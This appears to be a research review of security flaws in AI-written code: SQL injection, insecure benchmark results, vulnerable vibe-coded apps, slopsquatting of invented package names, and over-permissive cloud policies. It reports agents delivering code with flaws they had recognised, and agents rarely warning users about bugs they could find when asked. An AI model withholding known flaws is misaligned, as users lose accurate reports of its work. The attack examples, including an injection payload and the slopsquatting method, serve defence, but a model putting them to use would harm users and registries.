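Most of the evidence is self-reported. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, consider it still unclear how professionals evaluate AI-generated code. They asked 163 people in Finland how and when they check it, but have not yet reported those answers. They also plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals about their reasons. Interviews can explain why people skip a check, but they are a poor way to measure how often it happens.

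The samples also overrepresent American academics, users of a paid survey site and developers on public GitHub projects. Hardly any of this research covers people who don't think of themselves as coding, such as someone who asks a chatbot how to free disk space.

The tools have also changed since O'Brien and colleagues' survey, in which 61.7% of respondents named ChatGPT as their main tool and only 1.4% named Claude Code. Unlike a chat window, an agent such as Claude Code can write and run a script without anyone seeing the code, unless it has to ask for approval.

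Better evidence would come from recording what people do. With users' consent, a code editor or chatbot could log when a program appeared, how far the user scrolled, what they changed and when they first ran it. Someone who runs a 200-line script four seconds after it appears has not read it. A ten-minute delay would be much weaker evidence that the user had read it, since they may have been doing something else. Tang and colleagues used eye tracking, which shows where people look but is difficult to do outside a laboratory.

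Researchers could test whether users understand a program by interrupting them just before they run it, asking which files it will change, and comparing their predictions with what it does in an isolated copy of their system. They could also record the program's permissions and whether the user had a backup. Without that information, they would count an unread script that can only draw a chart the same as one that can delete a home directory.

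## Security flaws in generated code and in applications built from it

How much it matters that people skip reading AI-written code depends on what they would have found in it. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an AI for a function that looks up a customer's orders by email address, and gets this Python code:

```
def find_orders(db, email):
    rows = db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'")
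    return rows.fetchall()
```

The function inserts whatever a visitor types into an SQL query and sends the query to the database. A test with `ana@example.com` returns Ana's orders and nobody else's, so the function seems to work. But a visitor can also type `' OR '1'='1`, and then the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark has ended the address, and the rest has become part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every order meets the condition and the visitor sees them all. Programmers call this SQL injection, and they can prevent it here by changing one line:

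`rows = db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))`

The question mark is a placeholder for a value, so the database now treats whatever the visitor types as an address to look for. It finds no orders for `' OR '1'='1`.

Ordinary tests miss the flaw because they check that the function does what its owner wants, whereas security depends on what else it can do. An address with an apostrophe, such as `o'neill@example.com`, would have caused an error that might have alerted the owner, but few testers think to try one.

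When someone runs a script to clean up a disk, the files at risk are usually their own. Here the shop's owner publishes the function, but a stranger decides when it runs and what to type, and the customers whose orders leak never see the code. The function runs with the shop's access to its database. A read-only account would stop the visitor from altering orders but would still leave them exposed, because the function has to read them to do its job. The owner can replace the faulty line in a minute, but that doesn't undo any leak that has already happened.

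### Early experiments with coding assistants

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. They had it write programs in situations where a security mistake was likely. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), by Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, reports that about 40% of these programs were vulnerable. The figure applies only to those risky situations. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) summarises a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

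Insecure suggestions do little harm if programmers correct them, so other researchers studied the people using the assistants. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave participants a variety of security-related tasks, and gave only some of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with people who used an assistant to write C code producing about 10% more security bugs than people without one.

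The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Perry's team used five tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, while Sandoval's participants wrote only C. C programmers manage memory themselves and make many mistakes doing so even without AI, so a bad suggestion may replace an equally bad line. In a task that depends on one security decision, such as how to encrypt a message, a single bad suggestion can ruin the result. Both experiments still point in the same direction. In both, a person was still writing the program with the AI's help.

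### Agents that do the whole task

Researchers now often give a coding agent an entire task and grade the result with two sets of tests that the agent can't see. One set checks whether the code works, and the other attacks it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task was based on a feature that a developer had written with a security flaw, which somebody later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They tested three agent programs with four models from 2025.

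Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a program called SWE-agent, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions had a security flaw. Across all twelve combinations, this share ranged from about 59% to 86%.

Some flaws are hard to spot. One task concerned the password check in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Claude's version worked, and no single line of it looked dangerous, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The site therefore responded faster than for a username that didn't exist, and an attacker could learn which usernames were real by timing the responses.

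The agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then gave Claude more guidance. When Claude first had to pick the likely types of weakness from a list, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell to 50%. When the researchers told it exactly which weakness to avoid, 15.1% of solutions were both working and secure, and 55.4% worked. Claude had become more careful, but it also broke features that it had previously got right.

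Newer models do better, though they were tested on different tasks. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: rewriting a function, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The 450 tasks cover seven programming languages, and their descriptions never mention security. Of the six models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, producing working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came last with 16.4%.

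Wu and colleagues then gave four of the models the same tasks, with an added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

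For three of the four models, the one-sentence security reminder greatly reduced the flaws and hardly affected how often the code worked. These models could therefore have avoided many of the flaws without being told what they were. However, the user still has to know to mention security, and even with the reminder, most tasks ended without secure, working code.

Several of the researchers work on Qwen at Alibaba, and the Qwen model in the table also drafted the tests and task descriptions. It ranked in the middle, so this doesn't seem to have helped it much.

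### Rules that nobody states

The six models did best on memory safety, which means avoiding mistakes such as reading past the end of a list. Across all of them, 34.3% of attempts at those tasks produced code that worked and was secure. They did worst at withholding data that a program should not reveal (0.7%) and at refusing to connect to forbidden network addresses (2.4%).

Wu and colleagues attribute this to what the defence requires. A programmer can see from the surrounding code that a list has an end, and a careful one habitually checks for it. But the code doesn't show who may see a customer's orders. Somebody has to decide that, and the task descriptions left it out, as most users would.

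The corrected shop function has this problem too. It is safe from SQL injection, but anyone who knows Ana's email address can type it in and read her orders. To prevent this, the shop must check that the person asking is Ana, for example by making her log in. The function does what the owner asked for, which was only to find orders by email address.

An agent's own tests don't necessarily catch security flaws. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports files into a Java application. It wrote a 207-line program and 33 checks, and fixed a bug that the checks revealed. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had loaded the files in a standard way that lets whoever uploads a file choose which pieces of Java code the server activates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer loader.

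### Much better scores on short functions

Models score far higher on small tasks. CWEval, an older benchmark, has 119 short functions whose solutions average about ten lines. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) used it to test a system that looks up relevant types of weakness, writes its own tests and repairs the code when they fail. With this system, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced working and secure code 92.1% of the time. Claude Code with the same model and security-focused prompts scored over 6% lower.

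They also show that security advice can make generated code reject valid input. One task is to store values in the header of a web request or reply, where a line break in the value lets an attacker add headers of their own. Without advice, a smaller Qwen model never wrote code that checked for line breaks. When given general information about this kind of weakness, it usually blocked them, but its code also rejected ordinary lists of languages such as "US English, otherwise any English".

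Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to compare three releases from each of seven model families. They generated 100 programs per task with each of 32 models, 380,800 programs in all. In every family, the newest release wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the oldest did. Still, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the programs from the newest flagship models worked but failed a security test.

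Newer models were not always more secure. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weakness types that caused the most trouble. In one search task, code from older models searched for the user's exact text, while code from several of the newest flagship models treated the text as a pattern that could include wildcards and other special symbols. This makes the search more flexible, but it also lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match.

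The programming language also made a large difference. In tasks that required the program to verify a signed token, a piece of data that proves who a user is, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4% of the working Python programs. The usual Python library requires the programmer to specify which signing method to accept before it will read a token, so almost every model specified one. This design helps prevent the mistake whether a person or a model writes the code, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading the generated code.

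Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, reports a less encouraging trend. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* says that the average pass rate over four years of testing is 56% and has not changed, although the best model in its summer 2026 tests, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Part of the disagreement may come from the method. Veracode scans the code for known flaws, as its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* explains, whereas CWEval runs the code and attacks it. An average over many vendors' models can also stay flat while the best ones improve. Santos de Moura and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they compared successive releases from the same developers on the same tasks.

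The researchers chose tasks in which a security mistake is possible, which would rarely include a script that draws a chart, so these percentages don't give the chance that a given piece of AI-written code is insecure. Scores also depend heavily on the size of the task and the help the model gets, as the gap between 25% and 92% shows.

### Flaws that spread from nearby code

Wu and colleagues expected larger tasks to be harder. Agents did fail more often to produce working code when they had to write more of it, but they didn't produce less secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote its most secure code when it rebuilt a large part of the project. One possible reason is that when an agent fills only a small gap, the surrounding code leads it to repeat the original mistake.

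In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the more recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a missing check had once caused a memory flaw, and asked agents to write the code there. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the proper checks.

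GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of its attempts when the nearby code was secure, but in only 42% when that code was insecure. The average difference across the five models was 35.4 percentage points. Warning the models not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for every model but did not close it for any. Telling them to follow the project's style widened the gap.

The researchers then took flawed solutions from three of the models and asked the agent that had written each one whether the code contained any bugs. The agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, but they had rarely mentioned it before anyone asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of the cases where its code was flawed, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

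Twenty places in five projects is a small sample, and all the flaws involve memory. In a similar test with new web applications, which didn't depend on the code next to them, insecure code nearby lowered the score by only 3.4 points. But the larger effect occurred in the more common situation, where an agent extends an existing program. An agent can spread a flaw as people did when they copied insecure snippets from Stack Overflow, but without anyone choosing to copy it.

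### Two hundred published applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined applications that were already online, because a benchmark cannot show whether flawed code reaches the public. They searched GitHub for projects built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that turns a description into a complete web application. They kept the 9,041 projects in which an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code. The median time from first commit to last was about eight and a half days.

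The researchers randomly selected 200 of the 984 web applications in this collection that were running publicly. AI systems audited each application's code four times, producing 11,150 reports. The team merged duplicates, and another AI system then tried to confirm each remaining flaw with a harmless attack. Two researchers examined every surviving case and counted it only if both considered it exploitable.

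Deng and colleagues confirmed 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one, and about two thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. The most common kind, broken access control, lets people see or do things they should not and affected 64% of the applications. One healthcare provider's application had a flaw that exposed a large amount of customer information and another that gave an attacker full control of the server software.

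They also traced how each flaw had come about.

| Cause | Flaws | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | A page displays text from outside without making it safe first |
| A design meant for a demonstration | 174 | The browser stores access tokens in a code that anyone can reverse |
| Protection added in only some places | 110 | A new check covers new functions but not 11 older ones |
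| A repair that weakened security | 100 | A second login with a fixed password avoids an error in the real one |
| A safety step left to the user | 72 | A user uploads database backups to a public GitHub project |
| A postponed task that nobody finished | 50 | The login page never checks the password |
| An invented technical detail | 13 | The program calls an encryption function that does not exist |
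| An unsafe instruction | 9 | The instructions call for hiding a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

More than half of the flaws are in the first row, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding about rules that the task leaves out. The login page's code contains a plain-English note that password verification is still to come, with the words "For now, just log them in." Someone who can't program could have understood the note, but only by opening the file. An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because a user who types the right password gets in.

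The sample covers only projects whose source code is public, so it may not represent the many applications with private code. The study also has no comparable set of applications written by people. Deng and colleagues cite data from OWASP, an organisation that tracks web security, showing broken access control in 3.74% of applications, against 64% in their sample. They warn against comparing the two figures directly because OWASP's data come from different kinds of applications and different detection methods.

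### Databases open to strangers

A flaw in how a service sets up applications can affect many of them at once. CVE-2025-48757, an official vulnerability record from 2025, concerns the databases behind sites generated by Lovable. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, these databases had inadequate row-level security, the rules that determine which records each user may read or change. In a shop, for example, such a rule would let Ana retrieve her own orders but not anyone else's. Where the rules were missing or too weak, strangers could access users' data without logging in. The record gives the problem a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

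A flaw in row-level security is also easy to overlook when trying out a new application. The owner logs in, sees the right records and concludes that the application works. To find the flaw, the owner would have to test as an outsider, sending requests that the site's own pages never send.

By early 2026 Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day. Many of the applications' owners cannot read code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ranks coding systems by what a person still has to approve. With the more autonomous systems, the person approves only the finished application, and an owner who cannot read code judges it by how it looks and whether the buttons work.

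### Repeating the mistakes under different instructions

Deng and colleagues also tested whether better models or instructions would have prevented the flaws. They chose 70 flaws, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and gave an agent the same task again. When given an ordinary request, the agent using GPT-5.6-Terra recreated the flaw in 25.7% of runs.

Some of the three quarters of original flaws that the newer model avoided would also have been avoided if the original agent had tried again, because the researchers started from cases in which an agent had already failed, and agents are inconsistent. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, three identical runs did not all give the same result.

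The comparisons between instructions are more informative. Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced the rate to 11%, and giving the agent security guidelines reduced it to 11.9%. A more detailed request in professional language raised it to 45.7%. The agents seem to have followed the technical details literally and used less judgment of their own. The more capable GPT-5.6-Sol did no better than Terra, at 26.2%, while the weaker Luna did worse, at 39.5%.

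Asking the agent to review its changes hardly helped, at 23.8%. Sun and colleagues' agents found most of their own flaws when asked, but the two studies measured different things. Sun's team asked separately, after the agent had finished, and counted a flaw as found if the agent identified it, while Deng's team counted only whether the flaw was still in the code. In 90 of the 434 runs that recreated a flaw, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a comment or a warning instead of a fix.

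### Human mistakes and AI auditors

People write insecure code too. Every task in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark comes from a feature that a human developer got wrong, so the original developers would score zero on its 186 tasks. The benchmark therefore shows that agents make many of the same mistakes as people, but not that they make more. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to give programmers and current agents the same new tasks. Perry's and Sandoval's teams came closest to this, but they used assistants that are now years out of date.

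There is no good evidence that today's agents write less secure code than professional programmers, and on short functions the best agents may well write more secure code. But an agent often isn't replacing a professional. A shop owner who builds a site with Lovable might otherwise have bought a ready-made shop system, hired someone or had no site at all. The code generated for one owner's site may have no other reader, whereas many people can spot a flaw in a ready-made system or a public answer on Stack Overflow.

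Deng and colleagues' audit suggests that AI can now find these flaws too. Their system found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application. It took about 39 minutes of computing time to audit each of the 200 real applications, and one of its auditing tools, Claude Code, had also built many of them. Models may also make up for each other's weaknesses. In Wu and colleagues' tests, at least one of the six models produced working, secure code for 44% of the tasks, while the best single model did so for 25.1%.

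An audit helps only if someone asks for it and can use the result. Of the 2,125 distinct flaws that the AI auditors reported in the 200 applications, 1,186 remained after the later checks. An owner who can't read code can't tell which reports are real, so would have to let an agent repair all of them and hope it breaks nothing. Sun and colleagues suggest that coding agents should review their work by default before finishing. Deng and colleagues would go further and stop an agent from completing a task while a risk it has recognised remains. Either change would help owners who don't know they should ask for an audit.

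Attackers can use the same tools. They don't need to sort all the reports correctly, since one real flaw may be enough. When the source code is public, they can audit it without the owner knowing.

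## Package names that the model invented

The shop's SQL flaw was visible in the AI's answer, but other answers lead people to run code that the answer doesn't contain. Most programs, including those written by AI, rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code by other people. If the AI gets a package's name wrong, a user can understand every line of the answer and still install a stranger's program.

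Programmers usually get packages from a registry, a public catalogue in which each package has a unique name. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Running `pip install` with a package's name fetches that package from PyPI. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can publish a package on either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

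Installing a package can also run code from it. Koi Security, a company that looks for malicious software, explains that npm automatically runs any "preinstall" script in a package. It does the same for the package's dependencies. Python packages can run code during installation too. This code normally runs with the user's permissions, so one wrong package name in an AI's answer can give a stranger access to the user's files.

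Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* describes a case in which ChatGPT wrote a web application that crashed, then recommended installing a package to fix the error. PyPI had no package of that name, so the installation failed. If an attacker had published malware under that name, the same command would have installed it.

An attacker can look for invented package names by asking a model many programming questions and noting which of the recommended packages do not exist. The attacker then registers one of the names and uploads malicious code. When the model recommends that name to other users, anyone who follows the advice installs the attacker's package.

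Researchers call the model's mistake "package hallucination" and the attack "slopsquatting". Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attack resembles typosquatting, an older attack in which attackers register misspellings of popular package names.

### Two million recommendations

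Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

To collect package names, the researchers looked for install commands in each answer, asked the model which packages its code needed, and asked it which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 list of the registry's packages.

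Of the 2.23 million packages that the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they recommended, compared with 21.7% for the open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, while the lowest rate for an open-source model was 13.63%.

Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, and the other names came from the follow-up questions, so the 19.7% figure doesn't measure how often an install command in an answer was wrong. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so a registry that blocked names that close to real ones would have missed most of them.

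### One name for many users

Spracklen and colleagues also reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. The models repeated 43% of those names in all ten reruns, 58% of them in more than one, and 39% in none.

How often a model repeats the same invented name matters more to an attacker than how often it invents one. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model how to do the same task. If the model invents a package name in 20% of its answers and never repeats one, an attacker who registers one of those names can reach only one of the 2,000 people who got bad advice. If another model invents a name in only 1% of its answers but always gives the same one, a single registration can reach 100 people.

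The test probably overstates how often an attacker could rely on an invented name recurring, because it repeated each prompt word for word, while real users phrase their questions differently. Only 19% of the distinct invented names came from more than one model.

### Models from 2026

Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of packages they mentioned that did not exist ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. At 4.80%, DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was no longer far behind the others. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

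These rates are close to those of the commercial models from 2024. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took the names from install commands and code, while Spracklen's team got most of theirs by asking the models for them. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong when it referred to a package by a different name from the one used to install it, as Python programs often do.

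All five models invented the same 104 names, which an attacker could use to reach customers of several AI companies at once. The models mentioned these names 2,699 times, an average of about 26 times per name. Since Churilov asked each model each question only once, many of the names probably came up in answers to several questions. A search on this scale would cost an attacker about $1,160 in model usage fees.

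Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry, and such agents may invent fewer names. Some smaller models still invent names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented package names at an average rate of 24.7% for Python, and that nearly half of the packages a small Qwen model recommended did not exist.

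### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the security researcher Lanyado tested whether people would install a package whose name a model had invented. The name was `huggingface-cli`. A tool with that name exists, but it comes in the package `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package named `huggingface-cli`, and a second package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners.

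Lanyado counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads of the empty package in three months. Alibaba also included the package in the installation instructions for one of its research projects.

It is less clear how many of these downloads were due to AI. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads but notes that generated code may not have caused them. Someone who knew the tool's name could have guessed the package's name without asking an AI, and others may have copied Alibaba's instructions. The test is strong evidence that people install packages with plausible wrong names, but weaker evidence that they do so on an AI's advice.

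### An invented name in instructions for agents

In October 2025 somebody added 47 AI-written "skills" to a project on GitHub. Skills are text files of instructions for agents on how to do particular tasks. At least two of these included the command `npx react-codeshift`. `npx` runs an npm package, downloading it first if necessary. No package called react-codeshift existed, and the model had apparently combined the names of two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

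Other people copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, reports that the command was in 237 GitHub repositories by January 2026. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could and published a harmless package under it.

The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from automatic scanners and copying services, and then between one and four a day for the next five days. Eriksen believes agents following the skills made these later downloads, because unused packages normally get none after the first day. This is plausible, but the numbers are tiny and do not show whether an agent or a person ran the command. `npx` asks for permission before it downloads a package, but an agent can answer yes.

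The model had to invent this name only once, because people spread it by copying the files. They could not have reviewed the package's code, because none existed yet. Newer models that invent fewer names would not remove this one from files that already contain it.

### Malware with plausible names

Lanyado and Eriksen did no harm, and neither case was an attack. In *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, Kovacs (2026) reports another demonstration, in which researchers exploited invented names to run code through popular AI assistants.

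Criminals have published malware under plausible package names, but it is hard to show that they got the names from AI. In October 2025 Koi Security found a campaign it called PhantomRaven, with 126 malicious npm packages and more than 86,000 downloads. The packages stole access tokens that let programs log in to services such as GitHub and npm. Victims can cancel the tokens, but the thief may already have used them to publish malicious updates to the victims' own packages. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) reports another 88 packages from the same campaign.

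Koi says the attacker chose package names that AI assistants invent, such as `unused-imports` for the real package `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, but it doesn't show any model recommending these names. People could also make this mistake without AI, because ESLint, the tool that uses the real package, lets them omit the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in its settings.

The evidence of slopsquatting is even weaker for a campaign from August 2026. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher who thought the names looked either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names that combine terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words, which suggests that the attacker generated them automatically.

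Churilov instead checked 2,282 names that models were known to invent and found that 25 of them (about 1%) had a registered package roughly six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the test, but the models may have learned those names while the packages were still online.

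Attackers can use invented web addresses in the same way. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) describes two cases in which attackers registered addresses that models invent, one resembling a national postal service's and the other a bank's. Fraudsters have long used lookalike addresses, so the match with a model's mistake could be a coincidence. None of these reports traces a particular victim's loss to an AI's answer.

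### Checking that a package exists

Checking that a package exists before installing it, as users are often advised to do, gives them almost no protection on its own. If nobody has registered the name, the installation would have failed harmlessly anyway, and if an attacker has registered it, the package passes the check. The check is more useful to people who write instructions for others. It would have kept react-codeshift out of the skill files when the name was still unregistered.

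The wrong package may also have existed for years. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a user who wants to extract tables from PDF files and gets the command `pip install tabula`. The `tabula` package on PyPI formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The user needs `tabula-py`. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that half of the suspect names in its tests of local coding models already existed on PyPI. Spracklen and Churilov did not count this kind of mistake, so their rates understate how often models recommend the wrong package.

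To catch these mistakes, a user has to find out what the package does and who publishes it. Even that may not be enough. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a realistic project page on GitHub.

### Approved packages and waiting periods

A company can let its employees install only packages on an approved list. This blocks an invented name even after an attacker has registered it, and it works for employees who cannot read code. But somebody has to examine every package before adding it. Approving any popular package would take less work but be less safe, since Lanyado's empty package had thousands of downloads.

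The registries can protect everyone by blocking invented names. When npm removes malware, it can put a harmless placeholder under the same name. Churilov found 13 of these placeholders among the names that models suggested. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, but after Churilov sent it an earlier list of names that all five models had invented, PyPI replied that outsiders could still register 41 of them.

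Some package managers can refuse anything published in the last few days. This gives security companies time to find malware before most people install it, but it also delays urgent fixes to legitimate packages. An attacker can also wait out the delay. PhantomRaven began in August 2025, and 80 of its packages were still online when Koi discovered it in October. On the registry, these packages seemed to contain only a harmless greeting. They fetched the malware from the attacker's own server during installation, so the attacker could have supplied harmless code until the waiting period ended.

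Users can also stop npm from running installation scripts, but a malicious package can instead run its code when the user's program loads it. According to The Hacker News, the packages in the August 2026 campaign came with instructions for developers to load them in their programs. Installing the package in a sandbox would limit what it could access.

### Models that look names up

Spracklen and colleagues tried to stop two open-source models from inventing package names. In one method, they searched a database of the 20,000 most popular Python packages and added the five most relevant entries to the prompt. In another, the model checked its own recommendations and tried again if it classified a package as invalid. They also fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on answers without invented names.

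| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Looking up packages | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Checking its own answer | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented names the most but made the models worse at writing code. DeepSeek's score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. In the 2026 comparison of eight models, looking packages up reduced the average rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them, to eliminate invented ones.

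How well a lookup protects users depends on which packages it includes. A lookup that covers the whole registry will accept an attacker's package as soon as the attacker registers the name. A database of popular packages is harder for an attacker to get into, but it will leave out obscure packages that some users need.

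## Cloud infrastructure and access policies written by AI

A malicious package gets whatever permissions the user running it has. In the cloud, where companies rent servers, storage and networks from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), text files often define both those permissions and the servers. Engineers call such files infrastructure as code, and AI now writes some of them. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure files between January 2025 and May 2026. Excluding automation bots, 12.3% carried traces of an AI agent, and the share was growing. That figure leaves out anything a person copied from a chatbot without a trace.

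### Describing a result instead of giving steps

In Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool, the user writes a file that describes what should exist. This one describes a storage area, which AWS calls a bucket:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "photos" {
  bucket = "ana-shop-photos"
}
```

The command `terraform plan` compares the file with Terraform's record of what already exists, which is kept in a separate "state file", and lists the changes that would make the two match. The command `terraform apply` makes the changes, normally after showing the list and waiting for someone to type "yes".

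The three lines above are an executable answer even though they contain no instructions in the ordinary sense, because Terraform determines the steps. It creates the bucket if none exists and otherwise leaves the existing one alone.

A line missing from the file can also cause a deletion. Suppose the shop's file also describes its customer database, and the owner asks an AI to change the bucket. If the AI returns only the part it changed, and the owner saves that over the original file, the next `apply` will try to delete the database. Someone who reads the whole new file won't see the problem, because the file doesn't mention a database.

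Flaws in these files also take effect sooner than flaws in most programs. The shop's faulty search function did no harm until a visitor typed something malicious. But a cloud provider sets up a badly configured bucket or access role exactly as written, so it is exposed from the start (Shaw, 2026, *Compared to What?*).

### A firewall rule and an access policy

The following Terraform block lets people log in to a server remotely:

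```
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "ssh" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.web.id
  cidr_ipv4         = "0.0.0.0/0"
  from_port         = 22
  to_port           = 22
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
}
```

The first line declares a rule for incoming traffic and names it "ssh". The second attaches the rule to a firewall called "web". The third sets which internet addresses may connect. An address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many of them must match, so `/0` allows every address. The two port lines open only port 22, which servers use for remote logins, and the last line sets the protocol.

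The least-privilege version changes one line:

`cidr_ipv4 = "203.0.113.7/32"`

Now all 32 bits must match, so only one address can connect. The open version lets anyone try to log in. That is not a breach in itself, since a stranger would still need a key or a password, but it removes a layer of protection if a key leaks or the login software has a flaw.

An access policy decides what a user or program may do once it is inside. This is the central part of the broadest possible one:

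```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "*",
"Resource": "*"
```

The first line grants permission. The asterisk in the second line stands for every action on every AWS service, and the one in the third for every resource in the account. A program with this policy can read the customer database, delete it and create new users with the same powers.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, describe a task-management application with five functions that shared a policy of six permissions, although each function needed only one. A least-privilege policy for the function that lists the tasks would look like this:

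```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "dynamodb:Scan",
"Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:123456789012:table/tasks"
```

The function can now read one table in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, and do nothing else. Partial wildcards fall between these extremes. For example, `s3:*` grants all 106 actions of S3, the AWS storage service.

Writing the narrow version requires knowing the name of the action, the full name of the table, and that the function only reads data. The broad version requires none of this and is the same for every application.

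### Why mistakes lean towards openness

When a policy is too strict, the function stops and AWS returns an access-denied error. A user who doesn't understand policies will paste that error back to the AI. The AI can add the one missing permission, but the next run may fail for lack of another. If the AI writes an asterisk as a wildcard instead, the application works, and the user gets no error about the 400 permissions the program doesn't need.

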